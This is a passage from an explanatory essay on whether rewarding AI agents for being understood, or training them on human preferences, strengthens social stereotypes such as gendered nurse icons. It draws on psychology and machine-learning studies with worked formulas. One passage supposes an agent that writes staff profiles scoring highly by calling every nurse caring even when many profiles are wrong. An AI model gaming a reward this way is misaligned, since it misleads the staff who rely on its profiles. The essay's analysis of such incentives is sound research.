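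Newer systems also produce stereotypes, but the source is harder to identify. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of AI-written stories that begin with a nurse "and his partner" and still make the nurse a woman. In one, the man turns out to be a former patient and the nurse is called Sarah. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six image generators and found that every nurse they drew was a woman. For surgeons, five of the generators drew men at least 92 percent of the time, while the sixth, FLUX, drew more women than men. The contrast suggests that developers' choices make a difference, but the pictures alone can't show whether those choices were about which images to train on or what to reward afterward.

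To separate the two sources, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training it to be understood. They could give it the same targets both times, some who fit a stereotype and some who don't, and count how often it used a stereotyped cue. If the rate was already high and stayed the same, the data would be the better explanation. If it rose, something in the further training was responsible, and researchers could then train one copy of the model on success alone and another on success minus a penalty for length, to see whether the pressure to be brief caused the rise.

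Even if the data supplied the stereotype, the reward could make it stronger. Developers often train a model to score well while also penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior. For a choice between two signals, the best balance is

new odds = old odds × exp( (score of first − score of second) / T )

where *T* sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose that a model has learned from its data to draw the female figure for "nurse" 60 percent of the time and the tool 40 percent, and that *T* is 0.05. If the developers reward only success, the figure scores 0.85 and the tool 0.95, as before, and the model ends up drawing the figure 17 percent of the time. If each stroke also costs 0.06, the scores become 0.79 and 0.77, and the share rises to 69 percent. In this example, the reward for success weakens a stereotype that came from the data, and the charge for strokes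 makes it stronger.

A reward for success may still not remove a stereotype that is very strong to begin with. If the model starts out drawing the female figure 99 percent of the time, the same calculation brings that down only to 93 percent. In practice it might not fall even that far, because training can only reward what the model tries. If the model made four attempts at the nurse icon, just as the speaker in the image experiments produced four descriptions, it would draw the figure all four times in 96 percent of cases, so training would rarely have a drawing of a tool to compare it with. Someone who saw only the finished model, which would still draw the female figure at least 93 percent of the time, might well think the reward had caused the stereotype, even though it had slightly reduced it.

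## Do people pass on stereotypes because they inform or because they are easy to share?

People face a choice like the agent's whenever they describe someone who isn't there. Suppose a new nurse, Anna, remembers every patient's birthday and rebuilds motorcycles on weekends. A colleague with time to mention only one of these facts could choose the birthdays. That would be stereotype-consistent information, a detail that fits the stereotype of the person's group. The motorcycles go against the stereotype.

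A colleague who only wanted to inform would usually choose the motorcycles. Information theory measures how much a true statement tells a listener, in bits, as

log₂(1/p)

where p is how likely the listener thought the statement was beforehand. A listener who gave a nurse a 90 percent chance of remembering birthdays learns 0.15 bits from hearing that Anna does. If the same listener gave the motorcycles a 10 percent chance, hearing about them is worth 3.3 bits, about 22 times as much.

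When people retell stories, they tend to keep the details that fit a stereotype. If they do this because it helps listeners understand more, rewarding AI agents for being understood would probably favor stereotypes too. But a reward for being understood correctly might not favor them on its own if people repeat stereotypes to get along with each other or because they are easy to remember.

### Getting along

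Clark and Kashima (2007), in *Stereotypes help people connect with others in the community*, start from the idea that conversation has two main functions, sharing information and regulating relationships. They suspected that details that fit a stereotype are better for regulating relationships than for sharing information. As they expected, people saw these details as less informative than details that went against the stereotype, but better for connecting with others.

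These opinions about the details don't show what anyone would say. But Clark and Kashima also found that when people thought a stereotype was widely shared in their community, they passed on more details that fit it than details that didn't. They attribute this to how well stereotypical details connect people.

The direction of this effect is hard to explain if people are only trying to inform. An audience that already believes a stereotype learns less from another example of it, so a speaker who only wants to inform should leave such examples out. Lyons and Kashima's earlier paper, *How are stereotypes maintained through communication?* (2003), also found that retellings favored stereotypical details when people thought their community shared and endorsed the stereotype.

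Klein, Clark and Lyons (2010) found that people favored stereotype-consistent details more when telling a story to a friend than to a stranger. In a second study, pairs learned a stereotype about a made-up group, then either discussed it or thought about it alone. Those who had discussed it emphasized the stereotypical behavior more when writing for their partner than for an unknown reader.

Klein and colleagues attribute this to common ground, the knowledge that two people have established that they share. Partners in a reference game also build common ground when they both accept "the ice skater" as a name for a tangram. So a stereotype that two people have discussed might work like a partner-specific convention, and they could be drawn to it partly because it is easy to understand, as well as because it is friendly. These results don't separate the two explanations, but they suggest that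 a stereotype can become more useful between two people as they get to know each other, whereas the model of adapting partners in the previous section mostly gave reasons to expect it to fade.

Speakers, like listeners, can use a stereotype without believing it. *The "saying is repeating" effect* (Bratanova and Kashima, 2014) reports three studies in which a new stereotype arose because people tailored what they said to an audience. They later repeated it to a newcomer whether or not they believed it.

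The pattern also appears among Chinese students and in speech. *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* reports two studies in which Chinese undergraduates retold material face to face, in ten chains of four people each. One study used a research report about men of the Tchambuli, a people of Papua New Guinea, and the other used a made-up story about a football player. In both, people passed on more of what fit the stereotype than of what didn't.

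### When there is a correct answer

What people say about someone from a stigmatized group can depend on whether they need to agree or to be accurate. *Stereotypes as Shared Beliefs* (Karasawa, Asai and Tanabe, 2007) describes earlier experiments by Ruscher and colleagues in which pairs of students discussed such a person. When the students knew the person's group from the start, they concentrated on stereotypical details only if they needed to reach a consensus. In another experiment, students who thought they had to judge the person accurately talked more about details that didn't fit the stereotype.

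This is some of the best evidence for the view that success alone doesn't favor stereotypes. The students could use stereotypes in both cases, but their goal affected which details they discussed. Partners who need to agree can quickly settle on what they both already assume, while partners who need to be accurate have to deal with whatever their assumptions leave out.

Karasawa and colleagues' experiments give weaker support. In the first, 44 pairs of women at a Japanese university listened to a five-minute interview with a student. They then answered questions about her, such as whether she preferred a Japanese or a Western breakfast, and believed that each question had a correct answer. The interview mixed details that fit the stereotype of their own university, whose students were known as studious and reserved, with details that fit a nearby college known for fashionable, wealthy students.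 When told that the woman attended the other college, pairs mentioned more details that clashed with its stereotype, but when told that she attended their own university, they mentioned more that fit.

But a second version of the interview gave the opposite result. Pairs who thought the woman came from the other college mentioned an average of 3.00 details that fit its stereotype and 1.73 that didn't. Pairs who heard this version also saw her as typical of that college whichever school they thought she attended, so a few striking details may have dominated the conversation. The researchers toned this version down and ran a second experiment with 31 pairs from the other college. Pairs who thought the woman came from the rival school now spent more time on details that didn't fit, but mainly with the first version, where they spent 6.5 seconds on those details and 1.5 on the ones that fit.

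The experiments also had no comparison group that discussed the woman without expecting a correct answer, and the pairs had to agree on each answer, so the experiments can't show that looking for the truth made people attend to unexpected details. Ruscher's comparison of the two goals is more useful for that.

### Agreement without accuracy

Stereotypes can form without people talking to anyone. Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014), in *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, had 168 students learn about 27 aliens, one for each combination of three colors, three shapes and three ways of moving. At the start of each of 24 chains, the researchers gave every alien six random traits from a list of 48, such as "arrogant" or "tidy."

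The first student in a chain studied 13 of the aliens, seeing each one three times with its traits. The student then saw all 27 and picked six traits for each. Most students didn't notice that some of the aliens were new. The researchers trained the next student on 13 aliens chosen at random, with the traits the previous student had picked for them. This continued for seven students, none of whom knew that their answers would go to someone else.

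The first students matched 15 percent of the original traits, slightly better than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The seventh students matched 46 percent of the sixth students' choices. The number of different traits fell from 39 in the first student's answers to 22 in the seventh's.

A shorter list makes agreement easier. Two people who each chose six traits at random from the same 22 would agree on about 27 percent of them, so the shorter list alone could explain about 12 of the 31 percentage points by which agreement rose. The rest probably arose because aliens that looked alike came to have similar traits. By the end of one chain, blue aliens were mostly sensible and successful while green ones were vulgar. Such patterns let students predict the traits of aliens they had never seen. The first students did no better than chance at this, but every later generation did better than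 chance.

By the end, agreement had tripled, but the original information was lost. Only 13 percent of the original traits were still attached to the right alien, about what chance would produce.

The "accuracy" that Martin and colleagues measure is agreement with the previous person. A reward for communicative success also measures agreement, because it depends on whether the listener recovered what the speaker meant, even if that was false. When the hospital agent sends a pump to a nurse, success depends on who actually receives it, so a delivery to the surgeon fails. But the agent might also write short staff profiles, and developers might reward it when a technician who has read a profile picks the same traits the agent had in mind. An agent that described every nurse as caring and every surgeon as confident could then score very well even if many of the profiles were wrong.

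This can happen only if the agent has some freedom over what to say. If developers took each person's traits from reliable records and rewarded the agent for conveying exactly those traits, calling every nurse caring would not help with nurses whose records showed otherwise. The danger is greater if the agent chooses what to mention, or if developers train it on profiles that it or another agent wrote earlier. The alien chains resemble training on earlier profiles, although the changes there came from forgetting and nobody received a reward.

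### Which differences become stereotypes

The students could have organized the aliens by color, shape or movement. *Context and Perceptual Salience Influence the Formation of Novel Stereotypes* (Hutchison, Cunningham et al., 2017) reanalyzed half of the original chains and found that color had become the strongest guide to an alien's traits in nine of the 12. To test whether this reflected people's habit of sorting each other by skin color, the researchers removed the faces and presented the aliens as objects, with traits such as "shiny" and "expensive." Color still dominated, at least in the earlier part of the chains.

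The researchers then went back to aliens with faces but replaced the blue, green and red with three shades of a single color. This time color was the strongest guide in only three of 12 chains. The shades carried just as much information about which alien was which, so the students seem to have relied on color in the first experiment because it stood out.

The pairing of traits with colors was largely arbitrary, as no trait became attached to any one color across the chains more often than chance would predict. This is close to Lewis's account of how salience gives rise to conventions. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that sex, age and race may dominate real stereotypes partly because people can easily see them in a face. An agent that communicates through pictures could also use these visible differences.

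Unlike players in a reference game, though, people in these experiments never had to pick out one alien from the others. Hutchison and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments in which people passed down invented words for similar objects, and color did not dominate. They point out that a useful language needs different words for different things, whereas any number of objects can share a property. The chains therefore show what people remember when they don't have to tell individuals apart, whereas an agent delivering a pump does have to.

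### How old stereotypes come back

The alien experiments explain how new stereotypes can form, but people already have stereotypes of nurses. *Many mickles make a muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gender stereotypes would return after the researchers had removed them. Students learned about eight women and eight men from photographs. Each person had two traits that people associate with women, such as "caring," two that people associate with men, such as "arrogant," and two neutral ones. As a group, the women had the same traits as the men. Each student's answers became the material that the next student learned, in chains of four.

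The table shows what share of the traits chosen by the last students in each chain fit the person's gender stereotype and what share went against it. Both shares started at 33 percent.

| Setting | Fit the stereotype | Went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with no stated occupation | 39% | 36% |
| Teams with feminine-sounding jobs | 41% | 29% |
| Teams with masculine-sounding jobs | 44% | 27% |
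| Masculine-sounding jobs, repeated with new faces | 41% | 28% |
| Masculine-sounding jobs, all women or all men | 36% | 37% |

In the first setting, the share of stereotypical traits rose along the chain, but the final difference between 39 and 36 percent was not statistically significant. Stereotypes clearly returned when the teams had gendered jobs, such as "community outreach" or "mobility analysts," but not when everyone in the photographs was the same sex. This fits the earlier point that gender is useless for telling six women apart, though here the students only had to remember traits, and the lack of contrast was enough to keep stereotypes from returning.

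The bias was too small to detect at the start of the chains. Across the first three settings, the first students gave people 34 percent each of the traits that fit the stereotype and the traits that didn't. By the fourth student, the shares were 41 percent for traits that fit and 31 percent for traits that didn't. Later students also added more stereotypical traits than the first, so the bias seems to have grown as the material became more stereotyped.

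Even a constant bias adds up over repeated retellings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each retelling of a story keeps 90 percent of the details that fit a stereotype and 85 percent of those that don't. After one retelling, few people would notice the difference. After ten, about 35 percent of the details that fit would remain, but only about 20 percent of the others. A developer who checked one message from an agent could therefore miss a bias that would become obvious if the agent kept learning from its own messages.

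### Remembering and guessing

The evidence is mixed on whether people remember stereotypical facts better. Kashima (2000), in *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, notes that individuals often recall details that go against a stereotype better than those that fit it. The reverse tends to happen when information passes through several people. Kashima examined this difference by sending a story about a man and a woman through chains of five people.

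One explanation is that stereotypes spread through mistakes. People who have forgotten something may guess based on what they would expect, and the next person learns the guess as fact. In Dallimore and colleagues' first three experiments, the first students made about as many errors that fit the stereotypes as errors that went against them. By the fourth student, errors that fit made up 26 percent of all answers, compared with 18 percent for errors that didn't.

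A simple formula shows what this could do to an agent's reward. Suppose the agent tells a technician a fact about Anna and developers later test whether the technician knows it. The technician gets the answer right by remembering the message, or by forgetting it and guessing correctly, so the chance of a right answer is

r + (1 − r) × g

where r is the chance of remembering and g is the chance of guessing correctly after forgetting. Say that the technician remembers the birthdays only half the time but, having forgotten, would guess correctly 90 percent of the time. The technician remembers the surprising motorcycles 80 percent of the time, but would guess them only 10 percent of the time. The scores are then

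birthdays: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

motorcycles: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The agent gets a higher reward for mentioning the birthdays, although the technician is more likely to forget them. Without any message, the technician would have scored 0.90 on the birthdays and 0.10 on the motorcycles. The message about the birthdays added 0.05, and the one about the motorcycles added 0.72. A developer who counted only right answers would mostly reward the agent for telling people what they already assumed. The developer could instead measure how much each message improved the technician's answers, which would reward the agent for informing people.

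### What counts as success

The people Clark and Kashima studied thought stereotypical details were less informative but passed them on anyway, so a stereotype's popularity in conversation is poor evidence that it helps listeners find the right person. This weakens the simplest case that rewarding agents for being understood selects stereotypes, which is often based on the assumption that people use stereotypes because they are clear. It also weakens the simplest opposing case, that stereotypes will disappear if they tell people little. They may still spread because they are easy to guess or because they help people get along.

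The detail an agent would learn to send about Anna depends on what the reward measures. Suppose Anna and another nurse, Maria, are both at the desk, and the technician has to find Anna. "The nurse who remembers birthdays" won't help much if the technician expects every nurse to do that. If Anna is holding a motorcycle helmet, "the nurse with the motorcycle" will probably get the pump to her. A reward for correct identification would therefore favor the motorcycle detail, while a reward for right answers on a later quiz could favor the birthday detail, as in the calculation above.

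Rewarding an agent for rapport could also favor the birthdays, if people enjoy hearing what they already believe. People have their own reasons to want a friendly conversation, but an agent learns to produce one only if its training encourages it. Training could do this if developers reward the agent for human approval, or if the agent learns from text written by people who were trying to get along.

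It is hard to say how strong these effects would be in practice. Most of the participants were students, and largely the same group of researchers ran all the experiments with aliens and photographs. The story chains tested what people retell and the trait chains what they remember. Participants in these chains never had to act on a message to find a particular person, so the experiments didn't measure what is rewarded in the hospital example.

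None of the experiments had an AI partner either. Klein and colleagues' results suggest that what an agent learns could depend on whether people treat it as a stranger or a friend. If they treat it as a stranger, they may give it fewer stereotypical details than they would give a friend, and what it learns may be less stereotyped than ordinary talk. If they come to treat it as a friend, they may give it more of these details, and developers who train on those conversations would be teaching it to share stereotypes as people usually do with each other.

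## Does AI training reward correct understanding or human approval?

The hospital agent in the earlier examples is rewarded when a pump reaches the right nurse. Developers usually train chat models on people's approval instead. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. People may prefer an answer because it is clear, but also because it is friendly or sounds familiar, and nobody checks whether they could have acted on it. Training on approval could therefore make a stereotype more common even where a reward for successful deliveries would make it rarer.

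### How preference training works

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The result is the reference model. It then answers each request twice, and raters pick the answer they prefer. Asked to suggest a drink, for example, the model might offer coffee once and tea once. From many such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that

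P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(score of A) / [ exp(score of A) + exp(score of B) ]

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of about 0.41 predicts that 60 percent of raters will choose A.

In the third step, developers train the chat model to give answers with high scores, but penalize it for moving too far from the reference model. The penalty keeps the model from learning answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. As in the nurse icon example, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the old odds of one answer over another by exp(lead in score / *T*), where *T* is the weight of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), is designed to reach the same balance by training the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

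### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when its quality is no better. They point to research in psychology suggesting that people like what they have met often and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability *p* that the reference model gives it. The score then becomes

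score = quality + w × log(p)

where *w* is the strength of the bias. In the rule for the best balance, this bonus turns into a power of *p*, because exp(w × log(p) / T) equals p^(w/T). The model already gave the answer with probability *p*, so the new probability is

new p ∝ p^g × exp(quality / T), with g = 1 + w/T

Any bias at all makes *g* greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose a model draws the female figure for "nurse" 60 percent of the time and the tool 40 percent, and the two drawings are equally good. If *w* is twice *T*, then *g* is 3, and the female figure's new share is

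0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 0.77

The 60/40 split has become 77/23, although neither drawing is better than the other.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied its odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47, depending on which language model's probabilities were used to measure typicality. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would be rated more helpful about 59 percent of the time.

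The estimates of *w* were 0.57 and 0.65, but they can't be used directly in the formula for *g* because they are based on the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the comparison did not hold correctness constant, and an AI model made the choices in one of the datasets. Even in HelpSteer, ordinary wording may be easier to follow, so some of the apparent preference for familiar answers could be a reasonable preference for answers that people understand.

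### A small majority becomes nearly everyone

Typical answers can also take over without any such bias. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share *s* of raters prefers one of two answers, training gives that answer a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × s^(1/T)

If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the odds in favor of A are 1.5 to 1. With *T* at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, making them about 58 to 1. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 98 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set *T* between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies their formula to an evenly split reference model.

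| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at T = 1 | At T = 0.1 | At T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Favoring the majority's answer can help users. If answer A is correct and 60 percent of raters notice, users are better off with a model that nearly always gives A. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement was probably noise, which favoring the majority helps to remove. But favoring the majority is a problem when people actually want different things, or when both answers are fine.

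Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost completely ignores what a minority prefers. Without the penalty, a perfectly trained model would always give the answer that 51 percent of raters prefer. The penalty prevents this only by pulling the model toward the reference model, which has its own biases. Even at *T* = 1, if the reference model draws the female figure 60 percent of the time and 60 percent of raters prefer it, the trained model draws it 69 percent of the time. The problem remains even if the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly.

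The two effects can also combine. If raters choose the more typical of two answers 59 percent of the time, as in the HelpSteer estimate, training with *T* at 0.1 would take a model from giving that answer half the time to giving it about 97 percent of the time.

### Raters already know what the message means

A rater who compares two icons for "nurse" has read the request and knows what both are supposed to mean, so the rater can't misread either one, but the technician sees only the icon. If 60 percent of raters choose the female figure because it looks more like a nurse to them, their choices don't show that some deliveries will go to the wrong person.

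In the earlier example, rewarding only successful deliveries cut a model's use of the female figure from 60 to 17 percent. If the model were trained on these raters' choices instead, with the same *T* of 0.05, it would draw the figure more than 99.9 percent of the time. The two changes go in opposite directions, but their sizes aren't comparable because the rewards use different scales.

Raters could just as well dislike the female figure. Preference training amplifies whatever the majority approves of, so if 60 percent of raters found the figure sexist and chose the tool, training would almost eliminate the figure. People who wouldn't notice a stereotype in conversation may well notice one when paid to judge answers.

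### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. With verbalized sampling, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each. This helps because a model that favors typical responses tends to repeat one particular joke when asked for a single joke, whereas a typical list of jokes is varied. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct requests. In a test with poems, a model's diversity score fell from 45 before any of this training to 11 after DPO, and verbalized sampling raised it to about 30. The method takes more computation and sometimes lowers the quality of less capable models' answers.

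Restoring the variety that a model learned from its original training text does less to reduce stereotypes, because that text can contain them too. If nine in ten nurses in the text were women, a model that now always writes about female nurses would still do so 90 percent of the time after a perfect recovery.

Slocum and colleagues instead change the training. The usual penalty both keeps the model close to the reference model and keeps its answers varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety a separate weight, *v*, and raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/*v* instead of 1/*T*. With an evenly split reference model, a 60 percent preference produces a 60 percent share when *v* is 1, and 88 percent when *v* is 0.2. In practice, the quality of the answers starts to fall when *v* is high, so they recommend an intermediate value.

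Xiao and colleagues add a different term to the training, meant to make the model's answers match the reward model's preferences. By their measure, this reduced the mismatch by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. Both methods would stop a slight preference for a stereotype from becoming a near certainty, but would still reproduce the slight preference.

### Do models lose variety in general?

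In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favor one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer represented that side.

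Training on recognition questions restored much of this ability while mostly preserving the models' usual answers. Dierking and colleagues also tested a training method in which the developer specifies how often each view should appear. They deliberately used one-sided training data, so their results don't show how much of this ability ordinary chat models lose. But if a similar loss happens with signals, an agent trained on raters who favor a female figure might have trouble following a hospital's instruction to avoid gendered icons.

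Other work finds little variety in the output of models trained to follow instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for several options to be equally likely, these models gave the same one more than 94 percent of the time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning but fell with direct preference optimization (DPO). It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, so repetition doesn't always come from raters.

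There is also evidence against a general loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared how similar models' answers to the same question were with how similar people's answers were. On surveys, three of four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Supervised fine-tuning on more human answers moved the models toward the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it.

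Low variety is therefore not built into language models. But Skobelev and colleagues did not test preference training, and they accept that its narrowing effects can persist no matter how much preference data developers collect. They also cite research in which preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

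### When the favored answer is a social stereotype

A model can become repetitive without becoming more stereotyped. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for stories about a doctor and a close relative. Both of the stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. The stories repeat the name, but a female doctor goes against the stereotype that doctors are men.

Tests of reward models give more direct evidence about stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) had reward models score two continuations of a short text, one that fit a stereotype and one that went against it. Of 16 models built for scoring, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and 12 favored occupational ones, while none favored the continuations that went against them. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven favored the alternative.

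The preferences were modest and depended on the test. Five leading models gave a higher score to the continuation that fit a gender stereotype 52 to 67 percent of the time. The model with the strongest preference for gender stereotypes showed almost no gender bias on a second test, which compared sentences that differed only in their pronouns. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any chat models with these scores, so their results show only what such training might favor.

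Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender bias from human raters to finished video-generating models. They asked the models for videos of people doing 42 everyday activities, specifying each person's ethnicity but not gender. In one pair of models, men made up 74 percent of the people before preference training and 76 percent after. In another pair, the share rose from 88 to 92 percent. In one of the datasets behind the training, raters tended to prefer pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities, while in another they preferred women for 11 of 18. When the researchers trained a single video model with different reward models, its output shifted toward whichever gender the reward model scored higher.

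This is good evidence that raters' preferences can change who appears in a model's output. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the measure counts men across all activities. A model that started showing men baking would score as more biased, although it would be less stereotyped.

For text, the results depend on how researchers test for the stereotype. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after all its further training, which included more than preference training. When they asked directly whether "black" was related to things like revolvers, biased answers fell from 50 to 8 percent. But when they had the model pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet," stereotyped pairings rose from 64 to 91 percent.

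The researchers attribute this to the trained model's tendency to read "black" and "white" as colors, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Part of the increase may therefore reflect what the model associates with colors rather than with people.

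In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tested preference training more directly. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods and checked which personality traits and jobs it associated with writers of African American English and of standard American English. These associations barely changed with any method, but associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more.

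Other studies suggest that much of the bias in text models comes from earlier stages of training. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared eight versions of the open model Olmo 3 from successive points in its later training and found that the internal patterns linked to social bias changed very little. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found in hiring tests with Olmo models that age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed with DPO.

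The order of training may matter too. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) tested 16 models for bias against transgender and nonbinary people. The bias grew in most of the models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, but DPO alone typically reduced it.

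## Does repeated interaction replace the first guess or fix it in place?

A newly trained agent has no information about the technician it will work with, so its first message has to rely on what most people would understand. Each delivery after that gives it evidence about this technician. If the first message used a stereotype, the agent and the technician could use that evidence to find a better signal. Or they could keep the stereotype because it worked the first time, as Lewis's account of precedent would suggest.

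### Where short labels come from

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* shows how a model can learn to shorten its messages as a partner gets used to them. The researchers started with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They made a speaker and a listener from it, which played reference games with four similar images. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each target, and the training favored the shortest one that the listener understood. One of the four was picked at random and added to the game's history with the listener's guess, and both models could see this history in later rounds. Each game ended once every image had been the target five times. After hundreds of games, the researchers used these comparisons between descriptions to train the speaker with a method similar to DPO.

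The training never compares a description with one from an earlier round, so nothing directly rewards the speaker for using shorter descriptions over time. The descriptions get shorter because the listener learns. In an example with invented numbers, the speaker tries both "martini," the word partners came to use for one figure, and a full description of that figure. In the first round, the word works 30 percent of the time and the description 90 percent. Training favors the word whenever it works, and favors the description in the 63 percent of cases where only the description works. By the fifth round, the listener gets "martini" right 95 percent of the time, so training favors the description in fewer than 5 percent of cases. A speaker that learns from both rounds will start with the description and switch to the word later.

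The researchers then tested the trained speaker with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter while listeners' success rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, the messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. Listeners also responded faster as the games went on, and by the last rounds they were faster with this speaker than with the versions that hadn't learned to be brief.

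When the researchers rewarded success alone, people understood the speaker slightly better, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 percent over a game. It had learned that reusing its earlier words worked, so it repeated whole messages. When they rewarded only brevity, the messages became so uninformative that the listener, in this test another AI model rather than a person, did little better than guessing among the four photographs.

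The pressure to be brief therefore came from the cost term, and without it a stereotype gains nothing by being short.

But a stereotype can also have the advantage of being understood by strangers. Suppose the nurse at the desk is the woman and the agent can send either "nurse" or "lanyard," which are equally short. In the first round, the technician understands "nurse" 90 percent of the time and "lanyard" only 60 percent, because not everyone notices lanyards. "Nurse" then works where "lanyard" fails in 36 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 6 percent. By the fifth round, if the technician has learned both words and gets each right 98 percent of the time, each works where the other fails in only about 2 percent of cases. Training then no longer favors either word, so a stereotype that was better only in the first round can still become the lasting label.

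Which words last also depends on the other candidates. In one game, the trained speaker stopped mentioning kites because two of the photographs had kites. Similarly, "nurse" should drop out if both people at the desk are nurses, but it could well last if only one is, because it then helps distinguish them.

Models can also learn to use short labels by copying people, without a penalty for length. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 TV scripts for things that characters mention more than once, and trained two models to prefer the shorter wording on later mentions. They also trained the models to prefer the full wording on the first mention, so that the models wouldn't use a short label before anyone could know what it meant.

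Hua and colleagues tested these models with a word game like Taboo, in which the speaker describes one of four everyday objects without naming it. Over six rounds, one model's messages shrank by 26 percent, from 42 characters to 31, and the other's by 14 percent. Without the training, none of the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formed conventions, and their messages often grew longer. People still did better than any model, with messages of 17 characters by the last round.

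So an agent can pick up brevity from its training text even if its developers never penalize length. Training on first mentions could help keep stereotypes out, because a stereotype is most useful when the partners have no history, and that is when these models learn to describe things in full. On later mentions, though, the models copy whatever short labels the scriptwriters chose. If the scripts often reduce people to a type, the models might learn to do that too. The researchers didn't examine this possibility.

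### People and models play together

Most people use chat models that have had no special training in conventions. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested one of these, GPT-5, with 109 students. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same 10 tangrams, swapping roles every round and learning each time whether the choice was right. The table compares the first 10 rounds with the last 10.

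| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Descriptions by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 24% |

People mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater," while GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles. Two copies of GPT-5 began badly but were almost perfect by the fourth block, so they were using the game's history well, but their descriptions didn't get any shorter. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

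One explanation is that GPT-5 has the wrong style. To test this, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to write more like a person by using analogies, keeping its descriptions short and shortening them as the game went on. With this prompt, mixed pairs used analogies in 53 percent of descriptions, and their messages were about as short as those between two people. Of the people who played with this version, 59 percent thought their partner was human.

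The new prompt made the mixed pairs slightly more accurate, but they remained far behind pairs of people, and they reused less of each other's wording. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt used short messages and were highly accurate. GPT-5 could therefore form short conventions, but was much less able to form them with people.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need "shared interpretative biases," meaning that they already tend to see the same things in the images. For example, a person who calls an image "the ice skater" needs a partner who can see a skater in it. The result could also reflect how well GPT-5 makes out the shapes, since two copies of one model would make the same visual mistakes. On either explanation, partners who already see the images alike agree on a label more easily.

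### Do models use their shared history?

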